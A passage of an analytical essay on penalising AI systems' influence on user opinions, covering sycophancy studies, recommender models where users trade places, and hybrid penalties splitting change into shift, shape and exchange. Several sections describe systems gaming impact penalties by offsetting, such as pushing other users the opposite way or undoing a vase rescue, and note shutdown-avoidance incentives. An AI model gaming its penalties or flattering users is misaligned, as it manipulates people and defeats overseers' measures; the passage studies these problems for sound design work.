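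Another of their penalties takes a large set of utility functions, each a way of valuing how the world turns out, and measures the most that switching on the system changes the expected value of any of them. The Wasserstein distance has the same form. By a standard theorem, it equals the largest change in the population's average of $f(x)$, over all functions $f$ that change by at most 1 when an opinion score $x$ changes by 1. A small distance therefore guarantees a small change in the average of anything that depends smoothly on opinion. The guarantee doesn't cover votes, because a vote flips at the majority line. If everyone has a score of 49.5, a distance of 1 point is enough to raise support from 0 to 100 percent.

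Their proposal about detection bears most directly on common nudges. If no trace remains of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London, they argue, that person probably had very little impact. So they ask how many randomly chosen pieces of the future an ideal observer would have to examine to tell whether the system had been on. The observer stops when the evidence is expected to be more than ten times as probable if the system was on as if it was off, or the reverse. The amount examined rises as the system gets harder to detect, so a penalty has to use it with the sign reversed.

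For opinions, the observer could sample users' scores. Suppose the scores follow the bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the observer knows the exact distribution with and without the system. If the system moves everyone up 1 point, the observer needs about 920 scores to detect the change. If it moves each user 1 point in a random direction, the observer needs about 740,000, which is roughly three quarters of the users on a platform with a million. A penalty on detectability would therefore treat the two cases very differently, even though each user moves 1 point in both.

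Armstrong and Levinstein look for changes that someone could predict in advance, so they don't count every large consequence as high impact. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's changed mood decides an election. They consider this low impact because almost anything could have swung so close a vote. The same nudge applied to many voters would not be low impact by this standard, because the designer can predict that it will raise support by 2 or 4 percentage points, even though nobody can predict which voters it will sway.

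They also warn that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact. They propose making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, but describe this as a patch for one problem, not a general solution. Opinion penalties can also miss a large combined effect if each company measures only its own product's effect.

### Whether flattering chatbots spread opinions out

If a chatbot tells both supporters and opponents of a policy that they are right, both groups may become more extreme while the average opinion stays the same. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with and flattering users sycophancy, and it is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

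Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic AI affects political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with an ordinary version, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question them. A control group talked about dogs and cats.

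*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase it, though the researchers had predicted it would. If everyone in the invented population moved 2.68 points away from the middle, the average would stay at 50, the standard deviation would rise from 10 to 12.68, and the Wasserstein distance would be 2.68.

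Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found movement in the other direction. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

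The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. People leaning toward the higher choice moved down by 0.113 standard deviations and people leaning toward the lower one moved up by 0.103, so the average hardly changed. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

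The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that an ordinary chatbot makes people's opinions diverge, and both found that extra flattery moves the effect toward divergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, the share of its arguments that supported the user rose from 62 to 77 percent and the narrowing of opinion almost disappeared, leaving a difference of 0.033 that they could not distinguish from zero.

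The information a chatbot gives probably explains much of the rest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts, and people made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, flattering and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on extremity when they supplied facts, but not when they only validated or disagreed. A chatbot that gives facts mostly from one side can drive people apart, while one that gives enough facts from both sides can bring them together even if it leans toward the user.

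Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also expect some flattery and discount it. In their model, flattery pushes users apart only when it exceeds what they expect. As the model would predict, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others. The model would also help explain the political results. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded the flattering chatbots as unbiased, which would have given them little reason to discount what they heard.

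Discounting doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because extra flattery widened the spread in one and only cancelled the narrowing in the other. The subject may matter, since few of the 30 decisions involved political identity, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could have stronger effects on decisions that do. Personalization may matter too. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played the people. Chatbots instructed to agree or disagree had more influence when they also had the user's profile. This is weak evidence about real people, but commercial chatbots often do store information about their users.

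Online political discussion gives some evidence that opinions are moving apart. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, by enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30 percent of that side. Comments that appeared to be AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which reinforced views among people who already agreed and, less strongly, softened disagreement between opponents. Wang and colleagues had to infer which comments involved AI, and they measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed.

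A penalty on any change in the distribution could make flattery worse. If the two camps in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were equal in size and the spread within each camp stayed the same, the ordinary chatbot would have reduced the overall standard deviation by about 5 percent compared with people who decided alone, and the more flattering one by less than 1 percent. A designer who penalized every departure from that baseline would favor the more flattering chatbot, even though the ordinary one gave people more facts and more arguments against their own leaning.

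## Users who trade places and changes that cancel

None of the population measures described so far detects exchange (pattern B), in which 25 users go from 40 to 60 and 25 others go from 60 to 40. The two histograms are identical, so any formula that uses only them gives the same result as it would if nobody had moved. Finer bins, larger samples and perfect measurement wouldn't help, because histograms don't record who holds each score.

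When users trade places, large changes in opinion can leave the distribution the same. If the system swapped all 1,000 users instead of 50, gross change would be 20,000 points and there would still be 500 people at each score. Lanzetti and colleagues give an example in which opinions are evenly spread from −1 to 1 and every user's opinion changes sign. The average user moves by 1, half the length of the scale, but the distribution does not change.

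### A recommender that repeats what worked

Real recommenders don't suddenly reverse everyone's opinions, so Lanzetti and colleagues built a model to test whether an ordinary one could have a similar effect gradually. At each step, a user's opinion becomes

$$x_{k+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_k$$

where $x_0$ is the user's initial opinion, $x_k$ the current one and $u_k$ the stance of the recommended item. The user gives weight $\alpha$ to the initial opinion, $\beta$ to the current one and the rest to the item.

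The recommender doesn't observe opinions, only a reward, such as clicks, which is higher when the item is closer to the user's opinion. Every $T$ steps it tries a random item from a pool. Otherwise it repeats the item that has earned the highest reward so far. An item can earn a high reward because it suited the user from the start or because repetition has moved the user's opinion toward it, and the recommender has no data to distinguish these cases.

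The possible histories branch at every trial, so the general case soon becomes intractable. Lanzetti and colleagues solve two extreme cases. In one, the recommender shows each user a single random item, $u_0$, and repeats it forever. The user's opinion then settles at

$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0, \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

The number $\eta$ measures how much the user's initial opinion keeps influencing them. If it is 1, the item has no effect, and if it is 0, the user ends up agreeing completely with an item the recommender picked at random.

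Now suppose that initial opinions and the items in the pool follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each user's opinion changes by $(1-\eta)(u_0 - x_0)$. The difference between two independent draws has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, so the average squared individual change is

$$2(1-\eta)^2\sigma^2$$

The final opinions are also normally distributed, with the same average as before and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2}$. To compare the two distributions, Lanzetti and colleagues use the version of the Wasserstein distance that squares each movement. Between normal distributions with the same average, this distance is simply the difference in standard deviations, so its square is

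$$W_2^2 = \sigma^2\left(1-\sqrt{\eta^2+(1-\eta)^2}\right)^2$$

The table gives the results for a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Lasting pull of initial opinion ($\eta$) | Final standard deviation | Average squared individual change | Squared Wasserstein-2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7.9 | 12.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 112.5 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 0 |

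The final histogram is the same at a pull of 0.25 as at 0.75, although squared individual change is nine times as large at 0.25. As the pull weakens from 0.5 to 0, squared individual change quadruples while the distance between the initial and final histograms falls to zero. If a system could choose how strongly to influence its users, a penalty on this distance would favor total influence over partial influence. Partial influence narrows the histogram because averaging two unrelated opinions makes extreme results rarer. Total influence replaces each opinion with a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the histogram stays the same.

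This depends on the items matching the users. If the users averaged 50 and the items 60, the users' opinions would drift upward and the histogram would shift. A rough match is plausible on a platform where the users write the posts, but less so where a few publishers supply them.

In the other extreme case, the recommender tries a new random item at every step. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.7$, users in effect average many items, and the standard deviation of their opinions shrinks from 10 to 4.2. This recommender changes individuals less than one that repeats a single item, but it changes the population more. Average squared individual change is about 118 instead of 200, while the squared distance between the histograms is about 34 instead of 0.

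The choice of baseline matters here too. Using this random feed as the baseline, instead of initial opinions, would reveal the repeating recommender's effect as a difference between standard deviations of 10 and 4.2.

Lanzetti and colleagues simulated the cases in between, with a trial every 1 to 21 steps. Initial opinions were evenly spread from −2 to 2, and items were drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When users gave no weight to their initial opinions, the settings that changed individuals most changed the distribution least, and vice versa. This pattern weakened as $\alpha$ rose to 0.1 and 0.2.

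The paper's plots divide each value by the largest one in its set, so they show the pattern but not the amounts. The amounts are easy to calculate when $\alpha$ is 0, $\beta$ is small and trials are rare. The average user then moves by about 1.25, while the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the histograms is about 0.24, roughly a fifth as much.

In another of their simulations, the users started between 0 and 2 and the items centered on 0. Most users moved down, and so did the histogram. Trading places also requires personalization, because if every user in this model gets the same items, anyone who starts above another user stays above them. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) studies a recommender that broadcasts one constant recommendation to a whole network. When the recommendation is weak, the only equilibrium is one in which everyone agrees, and this would show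 up in a histogram.

In the model, all users are equally persuadable and don't influence one another. Unlike commercial recommenders, the model's recommender doesn't learn from similar users. Lanzetti and colleagues acknowledge that both halves of the model are too simple and that they had little data to test it against. The model is good evidence that a simple recommender can reshuffle opinions without changing their distribution, but it provides little evidence of how often real recommenders do so.

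### Gross and net change in incomes and elections

Economists who study incomes have long separated these two kinds of change. Jäntti and Jenkins (2013), in *Income Mobility*, define structural mobility as a change in how many people are at each income level, and exchange mobility as people trading positions. They also describe two benchmarks for a thorough reshuffle. In one, a person's final position is unrelated to where they started. In the other, the order reverses, so the poorest person becomes the richest. The repeating recommender with no lasting pull produces the first, and the population whose opinions change sign produces the second. With normally distributed opinions and a standard deviation of 10, a full reversal would make the average squared change 400, twice that of the first benchmark, and would also leave the histogram unchanged.

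*On the source and magnitude of income mobility in Germany* (Van Kerm, 2002) used a survey that followed the same households over time. For people between the 20th and 80th percentiles, income rose or fell by about 15 percent from one year to the next, but the expected net gain was close to zero. *What Lies Behind Income Mobility?* (Van Kerm, 2003) separated mobility caused by changes in the shape of the distribution from mobility caused by people changing places within it. Changing places was the main source of mobility in Belgium, western Germany and the United States.

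A similar split is simple for opinions on one question, because any gross change per user beyond the Wasserstein distance is exchange. This excess is 1 point in pattern B and zero in the other four patterns.

Political scientists make the same distinction for votes. Pedersen's index, the usual measure of net volatility, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the parties' vote shares. This is the total variation distance from the previous section, with parties as the bins. If the same people vote both times, at least this share of them switched parties.

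The actual share can be much larger. The British Election Study's *Explaining Voter Volatility* (2019) used surveys of many of the same people after successive elections. It found that 13 percent of voters had switched parties in 1966, 43 percent in 2015 and 33 percent in 2017. Net volatility was similar in 1966 and 2001, but voters were twice as likely to switch in 2001. Lane and Ersson (1997) call low net volatility "surface stability" and low gross volatility "deep structural stability".

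The two numbers can be far apart. *Comparative vote switching* (Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi) estimates how the British electorate moved among Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Conservatives, other parties and not voting between 2005 and 2010. The moves in its table add up to about 34 percent of the electorate, but the net change was only 6.4 percent. Between Labour and the Liberal Democrats alone, 2.4 percent of the electorate went one way and 1.5 percent the other.

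These estimates rely on people's memory of how they voted last time, adjusted to match the official results. *Electoral volatility* reports that relying on such memories led researchers to substantially underestimate switching in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, so the true British gap may be wider.

None of this movement required an AI system, since people's opinions and circumstances change anyway. Measurement error also looks like exchange in a linked record, because it moves individual readings in both directions. To find the exchange that a system causes, a designer needs at least two readings from each person, among both users and a control group, and can then compare how strongly later opinions correlate with earlier ones in each group. In the example with one repeated item, the correlation between initial and final opinions falls from 1 to 0.71 when $\eta$ is 0.5, and to 0 when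 $\eta$ is 0.

Even this comparison can miss users who trade places. Suppose two users both start at 50. Without the system, the first would drift to 40 and the second to 60. With it, the first goes to 60 and the second to 40. Each ends 20 points from their baseline, but the pair's combined record is the same with or without the system, because either way one user moves from 50 to 60 and the other from 50 to 40.

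### Changes that a penalty encourages

Opinion changes can cancel by accident, but a badly designed penalty can also reward a system for making them cancel. Suppose a system gains 0.02 for each point it moves a user in one group toward supporting the carbon tax, gains nothing from moving anyone else, and incurs a penalty of 0.05 for each point of net change. If it moves only that group, it loses 0.03 a point. If it also moves someone outside the group one point the other way each time, net change is zero and it keeps the 0.02. The penalty then fails to prevent the original shift and gives the system an incentive to change the opinions of people it would otherwise have left alone.

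A penalty at the same rate on gross change would prevent this, since each pair of moves would add 0.10 to the penalty. A penalty on the Wasserstein distance makes offsetting harder, because the whole histogram has to match the baseline. The system would have to move someone from 60 to 40 for every user it moved from 40 to 60. However, movement in opposite directions doesn't prove that a system is offsetting. The covert chatbot moved the two camps toward each other because it was instructed to argue with everyone.

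A system can also offset its changes over time, by moving an opinion, collecting the benefit and moving the opinion back. The standard example comes from Krakovna and colleagues, who put a vase on a conveyor belt in a small simulated world. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The penalty is measured against a baseline in which the agent does nothing and the vase breaks, so once the agent has saved the vase, it is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

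Agents with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the agent saves the vase and leaves it alone, and 0 means it puts the vase back. Agents with several of the penalties scored 0. All the penalties worked well when Krakovna and colleagues switched to the stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

A recommender might move users' opinions toward a candidate in October, benefit from their extra engagement before the election, and move their opinions back before a survey in December. The final readings would match the baseline, but users would already have voted. Monthly readings against a fixed baseline would detect the shift, but they would also give the system an incentive to reverse it quickly, since a 10-point shift adds 30 to the total if it lasts three months and only 10 if it lasts one. A stepwise baseline would instead discourage reversal,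 because shifting a user's opinion 10 points and back adds 20, while leaving it at the new position adds only 10.

So the stepwise baseline discourages a system from repairing its own damage. Lindner and colleagues use an example from earlier work to show why this can be bad. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Closing the door is offsetting, and everyone would want it. But if the penalty accounts for delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty.

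Lindner and colleagues propose that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something the agent did on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but undesirable when it reverses what the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase from the belt.

The same test applies to opinions. Suppose a tutoring system teaches a student that antibiotics don't kill viruses. If the baseline is what the student would have believed without the tutor, the penalty continues for as long as the student remembers the lesson. The system could reduce the penalty by making the student doubt the lesson after the exam, which would defeat the purpose of the task. But a recommender that has shown someone a misleading story should show them the correction. Both systems would be returning a user to an earlier opinion, and the designer has to know the purpose of each task to tell which one is doing harm.

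An earlier proposal would allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the system while its task stays complete, so that it has a reason not to undo the result. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real harm. Many tasks are never complete, and recommending articles is one of them. And a system that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

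Changes can also cancel across questions. Suppose a designer averages each user's scores on the carbon tax and gun control into one left-right score, and the system moves every user 10 points left on the tax and 10 points right on gun control. Every combined score stays the same, so a per-user penalty and a population penalty on that score are both zero. This is worse than users trading places, which at least shows up in a linked record. The designer can fix the problem by measuring each question separately and adding the sizes of the changes.

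Measuring opinions on several questions can help reveal when users trade places. If users trade places only on the carbon tax, the histogram for the tax stays the same, but the pairing of opinions may change. For example, fewer people might support both the tax and gun control. A joint table of the two opinions would show this change without a linked record. The table wouldn't reveal the trade if users swapped their opinions on every question at once.

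### Whether trading places does harm

If two voters trade ballots, the count stays the same. Swapping opinions across a whole electorate likewise doesn't affect a referendum or anything else that depends only on how many people hold each view. Jäntti and Jenkins report a formal version of this argument for incomes. The economists Atkinson and Bourguignon showed that if social welfare is a sum of separate values for each period's incomes, mobility is irrelevant and only the distribution in each period matters.

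For opinions, suppose the value of moving a user from baseline $b_i$ to $x_i$ has the form $v(b_i) + w(x_i)$. Then

$$\sum_i \big[v(b_i) + w(x_i)\big] = \sum_i v(b_i) + \sum_i w(x_i)$$

and each sum on the right needs only one histogram. Anyone who objects to exchange must therefore care about the link between the two opinions, meaning which person went from which view to which.

In research on incomes, people who care about that link often welcome exchange. Jäntti and Jenkins quote Milton Friedman's comparison of two societies with the same distribution of income each year. In one, families keep changing places, and in the other each family stays where it is. Friedman regarded the first as a sign of opportunity and the second as a "status society". Part of the appeal of exchange is that a family that is poor one year and rich the next averages a moderate income. This doesn't carry over to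 opinions, because opposing the tax one year isn't a disadvantage that supporting it the next year makes up for.

The analogy even reverses when final positions are unrelated to initial ones. Many people see this as a mark of equal opportunity between generations, because children's incomes don't depend on their parents', but with opinions it means that people's current views don't depend on their earlier ones. A closer parallel is income risk, Jäntti and Jenkins's term for unpredictable swings in income that most people would rather avoid even if their average income stayed the same.

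Whether a change of opinion is harmful depends largely on why it happened. The British voters who switched parties presumably had their own reasons, and hardly anyone would want to stop them. A recommender that gives two people good arguments on opposite sides may leave both better informed, even if they trade positions. If it wears each of them down by repeating a random item, it has wronged both, even though their votes cancel. Neither gross nor net change distinguishes these cases, but gross change at least counts both users' shifts, so a designer who cares about individuals has a reason to measure it.

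Users trading places can also matter to groups, because people's opinions often reflect their circumstances. If a system turns 25 rural drivers into supporters of a carbon tax and 25 city cyclists into opponents, national support stays the same, but the people who would pay most have become less likely to object.

Where people live matters most directly in elections decided by district. Lanzetti and colleagues point to the US presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, but California, Oregon and Washington moved toward them while Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina went to the Republicans. This was only partly an exchange, since the Democrats' share of the popular vote also rose from about 50 to 61 percent. Britain's 2017 election came closer to an even exchange. One in eight 2015 Conservative voters switched to Labour, and one in eleven Labour voters switched to the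 Conservatives. According to the British Election Study, these switches contributed to Conservative victories in seats such as Mansfield and Labour victories in seats such as Canterbury.

In a simple example, Party X leads 52 to 48 in one district of 100 voters and 70 to 30 in another. Three voters then leave X in the first district, and three join it in the second.

| | X's votes before | X's votes after | Winner before | Winner after |
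|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 52 | 49 | X | Opponent |
| Second district | 70 | 73 | X | X |
| Total | 122 | 122 | | |

X still has the same number of votes but has lost one of its two seats. If the six voters traded opinion scores, the national histogram is also unchanged, so a population penalty based on it would be zero. The sum of absolute changes would include all six changes, but the total would be the same if all six voters lived in one district and the seat never changed hands.

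A separate histogram for each district would show the shift without a linked record, but it would require large surveys. To put a 3-point difference two standard errors above zero in a close district, a designer would have to survey about 2,200 people with the system and 2,200 without it. Doing so in all 650 British constituencies would take about 1.4 million people in each group. The histograms would still not show exchanges within a district, but those can't change who wins there.

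## Penalties that combine both levels

Per-user penalties barely register a common nudge, and population penalties don't register exchange at all, because users trade positions and the distribution stays the same. A hybrid penalty addresses both gaps by including separate terms for individual change and for change in the population's distribution. But adding these terms together would count some changes twice, since a common nudge changes every user's score and also moves the distribution. Squaring the changes avoids this, because the average squared individual change splits exactly into parts due to a shift in the average, a change in the distribution's shape, and exchange.

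### Splitting individual change into three parts

For $N$ users with baseline scores $b_i$ and actual scores $x_i$ on one question, let $M$ be the average squared individual change and $m$ the shift of the average:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - b_i)^2 \qquad\qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - b_i)$$

A designer who has only the two histograms can sort both sets of scores and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. This gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance:

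$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(x_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\right)^2$$

where the subscript $(i)$ means the $i$-th lowest score.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation*, compare the same two quantities for a different purpose, which is to check how well a model's predictions match observations such as wind speeds. They prove that $W_2^2$ is never larger than $M$. Expanding the squares shows why. Both formulas contain the same sums of $x^2$ and $b^2$ and differ only in the products of $x$ and $b$. Those products have the largest possible sum when both lists are in the same order, so pairing by rank gives the smallest average squared movement. The two quantities are equal only if no user overtakes another. The gap between them is the exchange:

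$$X = M - W_2^2 = \frac{2}{N}\left(\sum_i x_{(i)} b_{(i)} - \sum_i x_i b_i\right)$$

The shift of the average separates out too. Sliding the final histogram back by $m$ points, so that the averages match, reduces $W_2^2$ by exactly $m^2$. What remains is the change of shape, $S$. Therefore

$$M = m^2 + S + X$$

and the first two parts together make up $W_2^2$. For the five patterns, the split is as follows.

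| Pattern | Average squared change | Shift of average, squared | Change of shape | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Common nudge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Exchange | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C. Mean-preserving polarization | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D. Offsetting | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| E. Concentrated push | 50 | 1 | 25 | 24 |

Pattern E includes exchange even though nobody moved down, because the 20 users who went from 40 to 90 overtook all 500 users at 60. The same final histogram would have resulted if 20 users had gone from 40 to 60 and 20 others from 60 to 90, and those shorter moves have a smaller sum of squares. With squared distances, exchange therefore includes any overtaking. The earlier measure gave no exchange for this pattern because it used plain distances, which count one move of 50 points the same as two moves of 20 and 30.

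*Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves that the change of shape equals the squared difference between the two standard deviations plus a remainder, which is zero when the distributions differ only in average and spread. In pattern C the remainder is zero, because the whole change comes from the standard deviation rising from 10 to 11. In pattern D the standard deviation falls to 9.25, which accounts for only about 0.6 of the 5.5 change of shape. A designer can use this split to penalize widening but not narrowing.

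Squaring also affects how much differences in spread add to the penalty. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) shows that, for symmetric distributions, the Wasserstein distance becomes more sensitive to differences in spread as the power applied to each movement rises.

### Setting three weights

A hybrid penalty can now give each part its own weight:

$$P = w_m m^2 + w_S S + w_X X$$

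The earlier squared penalties are special cases. The mean squared individual change gives all three parts the same weight. A penalty on the average keeps only $m^2$, and one on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance leaves out exchange. The last column of the table uses weights of 20 for the average, 2 for shape and 1 for exchange.

| Pattern | Equal weights | Average only | Squared Wasserstein-2 | Hybrid (20, 2, 1) |
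|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Common nudge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| B. Exchange | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C. Mean-preserving polarization | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D. Offsetting | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 11 |
| E. Concentrated push | 50 | 1 | 26 | 94 |

The hybrid detects all five patterns and gives A and C different penalties, which no penalty based only on the sizes of individual changes can do.

Suppose the system earns a reward of 2 for each point by which it raises the average score. Nudging everyone up $e$ points changes neither shape nor exchange, so the payoff is

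$$2e - w_m e^2$$

which is largest at $e = 1/w_m$. With a weight of 1, the system nudges everyone by 1 point. With a weight of 20, it nudges everyone by 0.05 points. The weight on exchange makes no difference, because nobody overtakes anybody in a common nudge. Multiplying the whole sum of squares by 20 would reduce the nudge just as much, but it would also penalize every other individual change 20 times as heavily.

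However, a heavy weight on the average can bring back offsetting. Suppose the system gains $g_i$ for each point it moves user $i$ upward, the average gain is $\bar g$, and shape and exchange have the same weight $w$. The best change for user $i$, from the system's point of view, is then

$$c_i = \frac{\bar g}{2w_m} + \frac{g_i - \bar g}{2w}$$

Suppose half the users have a gain of 3 and the other half a gain of 1. With every weight set to 1, the system moves the first half up 1.5 points and the second half up 0.5. If the designer raises $w_m$ to 20, it moves the first half up 0.55 points and the second half *down* 0.45. The average hardly moves, but the system now pushes half its users in a direction that brings it no gain, only to offset its push on the others. It would do the same to any user with a gain of zero whenever $w_m$ is larger than $w$.

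As before, a charge on gross change would prevent this, provided the rate was more than half the largest gain per point.

Another problem arises if the weight on exchange is too small relative to the weight on shape. Suppose a system gradually moves the users at 40 to 60 and the users at 60 to 40. Halfway through, everyone is at 50, the change of shape is 100 and there is no exchange. At the end, the change of shape is 0 and exchange is 400. With weights of 5 on shape and 1 on exchange, the penalty is 500 halfway and 400 at the end. A system that has moved everyone halfway can therefore lower its penalty by finishing the swap.

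A designer can rule this out by making $w_X$ at least half of $w_S$. As everyone's changes grow in proportion, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance never falls faster than the average squared change rises, so with this ratio, more influence of the same kind never lowers the total. The weights of 2 and 1 in the table just meet the condition.

### Weights or caps

A weighted total lets a system trade one kind of change for another. With the weights in the table, a system that gives up a 1-point common nudge reduces its penalty by 20 and can then swap 50 users between 40 and 60 without exceeding its old total. A designer who finds both unacceptable could cap each part separately instead. For example, the caps might be 0.1 points on the shift in the average, 1 on the change of shape, and 5 on exchange. Pattern C would just meet these caps, and each of the other patterns would break at least one.

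In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) study a similar choice for AI systems that affect people with conflicting preferences. They maximize a weighted sum of everyone's welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. They prove that the solution also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight.

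One example uses the preferences of 2,387 people over chatbot responses. Without welfare floors, some people did worse than they would have with randomly chosen responses. The floors protected those people, but average welfare fell as the floors got stricter, and most people's loss came from protecting a small number of others.

A cap on opinion change also acts as a weight that adjusts to the system's gain. If the system gains 2 per point, it will move the average up to the cap of 0.1, just as it would with no cap and a weight of 10. If the gain doubles to 4, the average still moves only 0.1 points, as it would with a weight of 20. If the weight is fixed at 20, doubling the gain from 2 to 4 doubles the nudge from 0.05 to 0.1 points, and a gain of 40 brings back the full 1-point nudge. A cap therefore helps a designer who doesn't know how much the system gains from moving people.

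But a cap gives the system no reason to stay below the limit. A strict cap on the average also encourages offsetting, just as a heavy weight does. The comparison with welfare floors isn't exact, because the proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues assumes that a mixture of two permitted outcomes is also permitted. This isn't true of a cap on changes to the distribution's shape, since leaving everyone's opinions alone and swapping them both satisfy the cap, but moving everyone halfway does not.

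### Designs that come closest

Nobody appears to have published a test of a hybrid penalty on real people's opinions. The closest design is Mariano and Frasca's recommender, which has separate terms for deviation and polarization. Their September 2026 version simulates 20 users in four communities with opinions on three topics. The simulation compares ways of calculating recommendations, including some that use only part of the network's opinions. It doesn't compare the combined penalty with either penalty alone, so it can't show whether combining them helps.

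Their deviation term is a sum of squares, so it gives the same weight to a shift of the average, a change of shape and exchange. There is no separate term for a common nudge. The polarization term also has a side effect of its own, because it measures each opinion's distance from a neutral zero. In the simulation, the weights are 1 on deviation and 0.4 on polarization. For a user whose baseline opinion is $b$, those two terms add up to

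$$(x-b)^2 + 0.4x^2$$

which is smallest at $x = b/1.4$. A user who would have held an opinion of 0.7 incurs the lowest penalty at 0.5. Apart from its other terms, the objective therefore rewards pulling everyone almost 30 percent of the way toward neutrality. Some designers may want that, but it is a form of influence, and the penalty encourages it.

Mariano and Frasca also acknowledge that their method can't enforce hard limits on things like safety and fairness. Separate caps would need a different kind of controller.

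Other designs cover only part of the problem. For example, the recommender in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) balances users' satisfaction against how sharply their opinions divide into clusters.

### Changes that still get through

A hybrid penalty can count a systematic push as random exchange, even with perfect measurement. Suppose half of a system's users are under 40 and half over 40, and opinions in both groups follow the same bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The system nudges every younger user up 1 point and every older user down 1 point. The overall average stays the same, and the standard deviation rises only from 20 to about 20.02. The average squared change in individual opinions is 1, and the hybrid counts more than 99.9 percent of it as exchange.

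With the weights in the table, this adds about 1 to the penalty, compared with 20 for a nudge of the same size shared by all users. Raising the weight on the average wouldn't help, because a system that gains 2 for each point it drives the two groups apart from their baselines would still move each user about 1 point.

A designer can add a separate penalty term for each age group, since each group's average has shifted by a full point and its own histogram would show this. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar constraint, which requires diversity in what a recommender shows to two groups defined by their stance on a topic. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) measures how recommendations change when a language model receives a cue about a user's identity. One of its scores measures how much the list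 of recommendations changes, and another measures whether the list moves toward items unusually popular with that identity group. The first score can be high even when the list does not move toward the group's tastes.

Separate terms help only with groups that someone thought to measure. A recommender might learn that people who watch both cooking videos and boxing respond to one kind of article, and no survey is likely to report that group's opinions. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would require testing 1,024 groups. With the earlier noise level of 10 points, each group would need about 400 users for a 1-point shift to be two standard errors above zero, or about 410,000 users in all. At the usual 5 percent rate, chance alone would produce about 50 false alarms.

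Opinions on different questions can also become linked. Suppose 1,000 users each have a score of either 40 or 60 on a carbon tax and on gun control, with 250 users holding each of the four combinations. The system then sorts them into two camps of 500, one with scores of 40 on both questions and the other with scores of 60 on both, by changing one answer for each of the 500 users who held mixed views. If as many answers rise as fall on each question, each question's histogram stays the same.

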